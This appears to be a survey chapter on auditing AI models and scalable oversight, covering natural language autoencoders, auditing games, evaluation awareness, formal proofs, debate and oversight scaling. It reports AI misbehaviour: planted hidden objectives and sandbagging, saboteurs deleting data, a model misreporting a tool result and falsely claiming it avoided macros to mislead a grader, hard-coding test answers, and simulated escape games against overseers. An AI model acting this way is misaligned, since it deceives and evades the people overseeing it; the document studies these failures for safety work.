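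*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a related weakness in one publicly released NLA, using its reconstructor as a stand-in for a human overseer. The test compared the real activation with activations the reconstructor rebuilt from right and wrong descriptions. When the wrong descriptions were of other conversations, the right one gave the closer match in all 320 comparisons. When a wrong description differed from the right one by a single false claim, the right one gave the closer match only 60.2% of the time. That result could be chance, since guessing would give 50% and the standard error, with a sample of 35, was 6.7 percentage points.

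This supports the distinction between identifying and describing, but only for claims about the conversation. A person could catch those errors by reading the transcript. Claims about what the model intends are harder to check, and the experiment did not include any.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence for NLAs. One is the paraphrase test from the previous section. Denamganaï got a similar result when an unrelated model rewrote the descriptions. The test is good evidence against a private code, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true, since a false sentence in plain English also keeps its meaning when paraphrased.

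They also deleted claims one at a time and found that deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The trend was noisy, and they call the reconstructor a weak check on any single claim. Šekrst and Geld reply that all the deleted claims were about the source text, so the experiment did not test any claim about what a state does. They add that false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the reconstruction depends on how closely a claim relates to the text and not on whether it is true.

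The interventions are stronger evidence. Šekrst and Geld accept that changing "rewarded" to "penalized" showed that the state affects the model's choice, but they deny that it showed the state to be a belief, because a representation of the instructions would respond in the same way. They make the same point about evaluation awareness. The NLA's measure moved as expected when researchers made a test look more or less realistic, so something in the model tracks the difference, but it could be a response to artificial wording rather than a belief about being tested. Their argument counts against treating the reconstruction score as proof and against some of the words in the descriptions, but not against using an NLA to find states worth testing.

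Bazzani and Mossing provide evidence that NLAs can find something useful. They asked the model Qwen3-8B to judge facts about writers, such as their native language, either from a text or from an NLA's descriptions of the model's own activations on that text. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question. Because the right answers were known from the start, the experiment could test whether the descriptions contain information that the model does not report when asked. However, Bazzani and Mossing also cite experiments on a task closer to the purpose of an explanation, which is predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In those experiments, several tools for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone.

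The best support for an NLA's description comes from a case in which researchers found evidence of the cause that didn't depend on the NLA. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Once, it answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before the prompt's only obvious cue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

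Šekrst and Geld object that this kind of confirmation is missing where people most need it, for example when a model may be hiding a goal. In a real product, nobody has a known answer to check a description of a hidden goal against, but people can still intervene on the state that the description names. Šekrst and Geld propose that an investigator edit only the words about what the state does. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score never supported those words, and the investigator marks them as unverified. If it changes, the investigator adds the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and checks whether the behaviour changes as the words imply.

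### Ranking the evidence

Suppose an NLA's description of a coding agent's activation says that the agent plans to delete a log to hide an error. The table lists five kinds of evidence for this claim, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What supports the claim | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | It fits the transcript | A confabulation would fit too |
| Prediction | A reader of the description can predict the agent's next words | The topic alone may be enough to predict them |
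| Reconstruction | The description rebuilds the activation | The words about hiding an error may add nothing |
| Intervention | Changing "delete" to "keep" and adding the difference makes the agent keep the log | The state may represent deletion but not a wish to hide anything |
| Independent confirmation | The agent deletes logs in repeated trials with an error to hide, and keeps them when there is none | Something else may differ between the trials |

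Whether prediction is stronger evidence than reconstruction depends on what is predicted. Correctly predicting how the agent will behave after an unfamiliar change to its instructions is better evidence than a good reconstruction, but predicting the next few words is usually worse. Confirmation by a second method is also weaker evidence when that method shares data or assumptions with the first. The repeated trials in the table are fairly independent because they use only the agent's behaviour, whereas a second language model that reads the same description and agrees with it adds almost no evidence.

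How much evidence people need depends on what they intend to do. An operator can reasonably pause the agent for an hour based on a plausible description, because the pause does little harm and the log is easy to copy. Accusing a developer of training a deceptive model would require an intervention and independent confirmation. If a company wants to release a model because the descriptions never mention a hidden plan, it has no particular claim to test. It first needs to know how often its tools would detect such a plan if there were one, and it can measure that only on models in which someone has planted a fault.

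## Do automated investigators find hidden faults?

Researchers can use an auditing game to measure how often an investigation misses a hidden fault. One team trains a model to have a particular flaw, and investigators who do not know what the flaw is try to find it. The investigators are increasingly auditing agents, which are language models with tools for examining another model. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives two reasons for using them: human audits take a lot of researchers' time, and a person who has learned the answer cannot play the same game again, whereas an agent can start afresh each time.

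### One game, played by people and by agents

Marks and colleagues designed the best-known game in 2025. Their target model exploits the reward model, a second network that scores replies during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version of this model built from Claude Haiku 3.5. It first trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. To win, an investigator must discover that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in the scoring; noticing a habit such as adding chocolate is not enough.

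*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier success at this task depended on access to the training data, which contains the invented documents.

Anthropic's 2025 investigator agent played the same game, using chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. If ten runs each had an independent 13% chance, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to tell the right report from the wrong ones. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

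In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an agent that had no access to the target model's training data. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the target and read its activations through a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models that turns an activation into text and back. According to Anthropic, it succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time, while agents without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions of the target's activations during that reply mentioned known reward-model biases.

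NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data. They did not help agents that had only the pretraining text, because a search of that text for "reward model" led almost directly to the invented documents. The agents with only the pretraining text did better than those with all the data, which mostly searched the material from later training stages.

The researchers placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, an advantage that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. Descriptions from NLAs at a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Bazzani and Mossing have since built an NLA that takes in activations from 28 layers, and it roughly matched or beat ordinary NLAs on most of their tests. They also found that longer training can make an NLA less useful to auditors. During the first 100 of 500 training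 steps, its descriptions became better at revealing when a book was written, but they then got worse even as reconstruction kept improving.

### Fifty-six models with planted faults

A single game is weak evidence about other faults, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 target models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that show it or documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour. The milder method had a model imitate replies that gave nothing away, and the stricter one also penalised confessions. Among models trained on documents, the stricter method cut the share of test prompts that drew a confession from about half to about 2%.

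The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, made up to ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. The table shows how often it succeeded with ordinary chat and with some of the tools the researchers added.

| Added tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | The target continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
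| User sampling, with generated prompts | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | The tool fixes the first words of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | Another auditing agent reports on its own conversations with the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the target's activations towards those of honest replies | 22.3% |

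In the three most successful tools, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts. The same techniques without generated prompts did no better than chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. For example, in two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

User sampling, which has a model write a user's message, worked well on models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. These models often wrote as a user who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. On models with the milder concealment training, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with this tool, but rarely with chat alone.

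Tools that use a model's internals helped mainly on the easiest targets, the models trained on documents with the milder concealment. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For example, a sparse autoencoder showed features about AI governance in a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, and the agent succeeded in eight of 16 runs, up from one. But on models with the stricter concealment, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

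A tool can also reveal a clue that the agent fails to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, and it means a tool's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it will help an investigation.

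The target's training mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter concealment training. On the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared NLAs, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not test, with other tools on models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. ADL, a simpler method that compares activations before and after the narrow training, did better on average than NLAs or activation oracles. It also requires no training of its own.

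### Models that underperform and models that sabotage

Human investigators can do badly in these games. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which investigators tried to identify models that hide their abilities during tests. One team built five models, some of which performed well only if the prompt contained a password. The investigators spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, and classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, fewer than the 2.5 they would average by tossing a coin for each model.

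They found that training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every model that had been hiding its ability. However, this training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

Anthropic's test of its own pre-release audit went better, though the faults were easier to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with these models and two harmless ones. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then classified all five models correctly within two hours.

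The agent's own scores and summary report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but lost that evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. As in breast-cancer screening with AI support, the agent had narrowed the search to cases a person could check.

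### Audits of real models before release

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers used NLAs to look for the causes of odd behaviour they had already seen, such as an early version of the model answering English prompts in another language. Besides the Russian example described earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined switches into Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In all five transcripts, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the new language well before the model used it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages, a pattern that random mentions would not produce.

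The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was not English. The researchers confirmed a cause when they found training examples with untranslated answers. A stricter test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether it still switched languages. The faulty data also doesn't show that the model held a belief about the user, because the model could have learned a simpler link between certain cues and certain languages.

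In the other case, the model silently ignored the rigged code tool's wrong result. The NLA descriptions indicated that the model had relied on its own earlier answer, and an attribution graph confirmed this. The descriptions also referred to deception at the token where the model misreported the result, but not earlier. The researchers concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The graph supports their account of where the answer came from, but it does not test their conclusion about intent, which matters more for safety.

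Intent is just as hard to confirm in later audits. Claude Mythos Preview, told to complete a task without macros, used one and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The NLA described the line as a way to mislead a grader. Anyone can confirm that the line is false, but they can't confirm why the model wrote it. Bazzani and Mossing report that in the audit of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs found apparent reasoning about a grader where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Auditors therefore had no visible statement to check the descriptions against.

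### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. It may not if it has evaluation awareness, meaning that it represents that it is being tested. In one Anthropic test, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's descriptions included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model refrained because it had recognised a test, the result is weak evidence of what it would do in a real office.

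Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute that show why this can mislead. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted less often than Opus 4.5, at 2.3% compared with 11.0%.

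To detect when a model was aware of being tested but didn't mention it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced NLA descriptions of 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading program found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although its responses never mentioned this. It was also aware on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The figure for ordinary conversations with Claude was below 1%.

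No one can check these figures, because no one can observe whether the model recognised a particular test. Asking it afterwards may lead it to notice something it had missed. Knowing that a prompt came from a benchmark isn't enough either, since the model may have treated it as an ordinary request.

The researchers therefore checked whether the measure moved in the right direction when they changed the conditions:

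- They compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on ten of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. In real coding sessions, it flagged two of 50 transcripts, both of them conversations about designing tests.
- They computed a direction from the difference between activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matched prompt that did not. Adding this direction raised the measure on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
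- They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone puzzling over a lab result. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

Together these results are good evidence that the NLA detects something related to being tested. But as Šekrst and Geld object, that something could still be artificial wording rather than a belief. The second check answers part of this objection, because the researchers changed the activations but not the test's wording. However, the direction they added came from text that announced a test, so the NLA may just have described that added topic.

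The percentages are also hard to interpret on their own. If the grading program wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, checking 50 per transcript would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, because 50 random tokens from a long response often did not include the passage where the model mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

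Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing answers by training the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognised a test, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations. Their score was the chance that a randomly chosen case with the symbol would rank above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The median scores over four sets of prompts were 0.66 for the best probe, 0.63 for the best activation oracle reading, and 0.72 for the best reading from the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words. They did not test NLAs.

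Even this symbol is an imperfect label of awareness. The model used it on nearly every question from a standard multiple-choice exam, but on at most about 6% of tasks that involved using tools, even when its instructions said it was being tested. The experiment shows that three common methods cannot reliably predict a trained signal of awareness. They may do better or worse on awareness that models have not been trained to signal.

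### Are planted faults easier to find?

The main objection to auditing games is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, whereas a natural fault may be more diffuse. Players also know that they are looking for a planted behaviour. In the reward-model game, the target was trained on documents that described its flaw, so there was a phrase for the NLA to find. A natural fault may not be described anywhere in the training data.

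Planted faults can also be harder to find, because researchers often train the models to conceal them. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't have to reason about it in writing, while one that developed the habit by itself might reveal it in its written reasoning. The games show that detection rates vary greatly with how a fault arose, but they don't show that natural faults are always harder to detect.

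The pre-release cases partly answer the objection, since nobody planted the language switching or the misreported tool result. They show that NLAs can help researchers trace a natural fault to its cause. But in both cases the behaviour was visible before anyone looked inside the model, so neither shows that an audit would find a fault with no outward sign. Nobody knows how many faults the same audits missed, and some faults were discovered only after they caused harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company's systems.

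So the real audits have found natural faults, but we have detection rates only for the artificial faults in the games. The missing rate matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain kind of hidden fault. If the agent would find such a fault 86.6% of the time, as the best tool did on the easiest models in AuditBench, a report of no fault lowers that chance to about 1.5%. If it would find the fault only 22.2% of the time, the average on the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 8%. Running the agent again would add less evidence than an independent test if it keeps missing the fault for the same reason.

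## Who checks the checker?

People who release a model because an auditing agent found no faults in it need a reason to think the agent would have found any that existed. A second agent could check the first, but then people need a reason to trust the second, and adding a third raises the same problem.

In practice, checking often stops when people run out of time. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects for security flaws, and it reported 23,019 candidates. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. If the other 21,119 were equally reliable, about 1,930 would be false alarms. The true number is probably higher, because the reviewed candidates were unlikely to be a random sample. The model was much worse at judging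 how serious a flaw was. Among 27 flaws that had received official catalogue numbers, it rated eight as critical, and independent scoring confirmed only one of those ratings.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson (1984), a co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the classic statement of the problem in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a trick involving a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the machine code a computer runs. The compiler for the language C is itself written in C, so programmers use the old version to translate each new one.

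Thompson added lines to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and changed it during translation, so that it accepted a password he knew as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed those lines, so he added more lines that recognised the compiler itself and inserted both additions whenever someone translated it. He translated this version once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted the extra lines from the source code. From then on, any compiler built from the clean source code still contained both additions, because the old compiler put them back.

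No amount of reading source code would reveal the trick. Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not write entirely themselves. He added that someone could do the same thing at a lower level, even in the hardware, where it would be harder still to detect. He suggested that it is perhaps more important to trust the people who wrote the software.

That advice is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote its weights. Models now help to build their successors, so a fault could pass from one generation to the next even if the training code looked clean. The fault would be less certain to survive than Thompson's change, which he designed to copy itself exactly.

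His trick has a weakness. Someone who suspects a compiler can translate its clean source code with another compiler, made by an unrelated team, and then use the result to translate the same source code again. If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler, and it always gives the same output for the same input, this second translation will exactly match the suspect compiler's own translation of the code. A mismatch means something is wrong. To escape detection, Thompson would have had to get the same trick into the other team's compiler.

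### When checking is easier than doing

Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. The checker can then be simple enough for a person to understand completely, so no further checker is necessary.

A good example is multiplying two square matrices, which are tables of numbers. To fill one cell of the product, a program multiplies a row of the first table by a column of the second, entry by entry, and adds up the results. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes 1,000 multiplications for each of a million cells, or a billion in all. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the result with much less computation.

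Suppose an untrusted program returns C as the product of two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers, A and B. The checker picks a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is right, the two always match. Each trial multiplies a table by a list three times. Each of those steps takes a million ordinary multiplications, so a trial takes three million instead of the billion needed to multiply A by B the standard way.

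A wrong product can pass by luck. If A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2), the product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). Say the program returns 9 instead of 8 in the last cell. There are four possible lists:

| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Match |
| 1, 0 | 4, 10 | 4, 10 | Match |
| 0, 1 | 4, 8 | 4, 9 | Mismatch |
| 1, 1 | 8, 18 | 8, 19 | Mismatch |

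Half the lists expose the mistake, and at least half will do so for any wrong product of any size. If a cell in column j is wrong, changing only the jth entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the two sides of the comparison by different amounts in that cell's row, so they can agree for at most one of the two values. A wrong product therefore passes one trial with a probability of at most 1/2, and passes 20 trials, each with a new random list, with a probability of at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Those 20 trials take 60 million multiplications, 6% of the number needed to do the work again.

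This guarantee holds even if the program that produced C is far more capable than the checker and is trying to deceive it, as long as the program cannot predict the random lists before it gives its answer. The checker takes only a few lines of code. Its owner still has to trust the computer that runs it, but could repeat the test on several unrelated machines.

### Proofs that a small program can check

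Mathematical proofs have the same advantage if someone writes them out in enough detail. Define 1 as next(0), 2 as next(1), and so on, and allow two rules for addition: n + 0 = n, and n + next(m) = next(n + m). A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 then runs as follows:

1. 2 + 2 = next(2 + 1), by the rule for next.
2. 2 + 1 = next(2 + 0), by the same rule.
3. 2 + 0 = 2, by the rule for zero.
4. So 2 + 2 = next(next(2)), which is 4.

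A proof checker compares each line with the rule it cites. If line 3 were "2 + 0 = 3", it would match neither rule, and the checker would reject the proof. It can do this without an explanation of why the proof works or how anyone found it.

Lean, a programming language for writing both software and proofs, checks proofs with a component called the kernel, which Lean (2026) describes as small. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that language models are well suited to writing proofs because it does not matter if they make things up. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

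People can know that a result is true before any of them fully understands why. Claude helped to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof's 17 million lines within about a day. The mathematician who worked with Claude said that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

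Proofs can also cover software. In an October 2026 project with Theorem, a verification company, Anthropic used Claude to prove safety properties of 123 open-source libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs, into mathematical specifications. Claude then wrote proofs that 239 entry points, the places where other software calls a library, would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Where Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the new version.

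Testing had missed some of these bugs for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. A proof can cover such a case because it applies to every input within its limits. A comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that Rice's theorem does not rule out such proofs, because engineers can design a system with them in mind.

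Claude's proofs concerned the compiled machine code, so they would cover a fault that a compiler had introduced. They would not have caught Thompson's backdoor, though. His login program accepted an extra password without ever crashing, and a proof that a program cannot crash does not rule that out.

### Someone has to state the right property

Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this problem specification risk. Lean can verify that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one its author intended. For instance, someone might specify a sorting program by requiring its output to be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

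In mathematics people can usually deal with this risk, because the statement of a theorem is much shorter than its proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives the example of a complicated statement named "TheRiemannHypothesis" that actually states something else. The groups that checked the Riemann proof therefore certified the statement as well. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude formalised the proof in a little under two weeks, and that a separate program confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

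Software has many more rules to state, and programmers leave a lot of them unwritten. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known bugs in which a program broke one of its own rules (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, 2026). Using a method based on informal proofs, the model found eight bugs when it had to work out the rules from the source code and all 21 when the researchers supplied them. With ordinary code review, it found 11 without the rules and 20 with them. Some of the improvement may have come from the fact that naming the broken rule also tells the model where to look.

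Even a correct proof covers only part of a running system. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes an account of a test that ran a verified program 105 million times. The test found no memory errors in the application's own code, but it found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered.

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes that the verifier check the answer while a person checks the question. This suits claims that people can state exactly, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory". Nobody has an equally exact definition of "this model will not mislead its users". A proof about a language model would also have to cover billions of weights, and the results on verifying networks suggest that this could take a great deal of computation even with a good definition.

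### Letting two systems argue

If nobody can write a specification, people need another way to judge an answer. One is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. A judge who could not find the flaw in a long argument may still recognise it when an opponent points it out.

Suppose one system gives a total for a million numbers, and another says the total is wrong. The judge can add two numbers but has no time to add a million. The claimant has to give the total of each half of the list. If the two don't add up to the claimed total, the judge can see the error. If they do, and the claim is false, at least one half-total must also be wrong, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong total. The claimant then splits that half, and the process repeats. After 20 rounds, the dispute is about a single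 number, which the judge can check against the list.

If the original total was right, the claimant can give true figures throughout, and the opponent ends up disputing a number that is plainly correct. Either way, the judge reaches the right answer after 20 additions and one look at the list.

Debate takes this idea from interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. For example, a colour-blind person can test a friend's claim that two balls differ in colour. The person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

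In theory, questioning or debate makes a weak judge much more powerful. A judge limited to polynomial time can settle the problems in NP if it is given a single written proof. If it can ask questions, or follow a debate between perfect players, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

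Real arguments rarely split as neatly as a sum. A dispute about economic policy may end in a question that the judge is no better able to answer than before. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) also point out that the debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true. Even the debate about the sum would fail if the opponent deliberately picked the half that was correct.

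### Weak supervisors and strong students

Another approach is to train a strong model on a weak supervisor's judgments and hope that it outperforms the supervisor. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this using small models in place of people and larger models in place of future AI. A small model labelled the training examples, with some mistakes, and a large model was trained on those labels.

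They measured how much of the gap between the two models the training had closed. For example, if the weak supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on the supervisor's labels but 90% when trained on correct labels, the training has closed 20 of the 30 points, or two thirds of the gap. In one version of the experiment, GPT-4 was trained on labels from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, it then performed roughly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are both far stronger than the supervisor.

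The likely reason is that GPT-4 already had most of the relevant ability, so the labels mostly had to show it which task to do. Scattered mistakes in the labels are also harder to imitate than a supervisor's consistent ones. For example, if people always approved of answers that sounded confident, a capable student could learn to sound confident. Researchers could calculate the recovered gap only because they had the right answers, which people will not have when a model goes beyond what they know.

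### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They ran games between a "Guard", which tries to catch or resist another model, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past the Guard. They gave every model a rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. A player rated 200 points below the opponent should win 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points below should win 9%.

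They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen model is rated 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
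| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Encouragingly, though, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped attackers more than inspectors. This was because more capable attackers wrote altered programs that worked more often, not because they hid the malicious part better.

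These estimates already assume the best use of a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues count a chain as successful only if every step succeeds, so they multiply the chances of success at each step. As an invented example of the tradeoff, suppose that the game favours overseers by 400 points when both sides are equally capable, that the final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game.

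| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance per step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps work much better than one, but the chain still fails two times in three. Using more than four does more harm than good, because each step is another chance to fail. If the game favours the model being overseen, adding steps does not help.

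A chain also has to work every time a developer builds a new model. If each round had a 1% chance of failure and one failure meant losing control for good, the chance of still being in control would fall to half after 69 rounds. With a new model every two months, that would take eleven and a half years.

The games were simple, and the attackers were early 2025 models assigned a role. A model trained to deceive might behave differently, and newer models may have changed the balance between attackers and overseers. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for any actual system. But if the steps are independent, the chances multiply in the same way whichever models play.

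### Checkers with the same blind spots

People can also use several checkers and hope that one notices what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether they tend to miss the same things. If two checkers each miss a fraction p of all faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the fraction that both miss is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of faults. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. If the checkers are identical, they miss the same 10%, so the second one adds nothing.

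Language models' errors are much more alike than those of independent checkers would be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33%. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. So when two models are both wrong, comparing their answers will often reveal no disagreement. This is separate from the ρ in the sum above, which concerns whether two checkers fail on the same cases.

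Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced a connection. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and designs. If that continues, people will find it harder to get an independent second opinion as models improve.

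A model that grades another has a related problem. It accepts wrong answers when it would have made the same mistake, and rejects right answers that it didn't know. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company, and underrated models more accurate than themselves. A weak overseer of a strong system will likewise often reject answers that are better than its own.

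Voting does not solve this. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 real models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Language models that explain other models can also share mistakes, so their agreement can mislead people.

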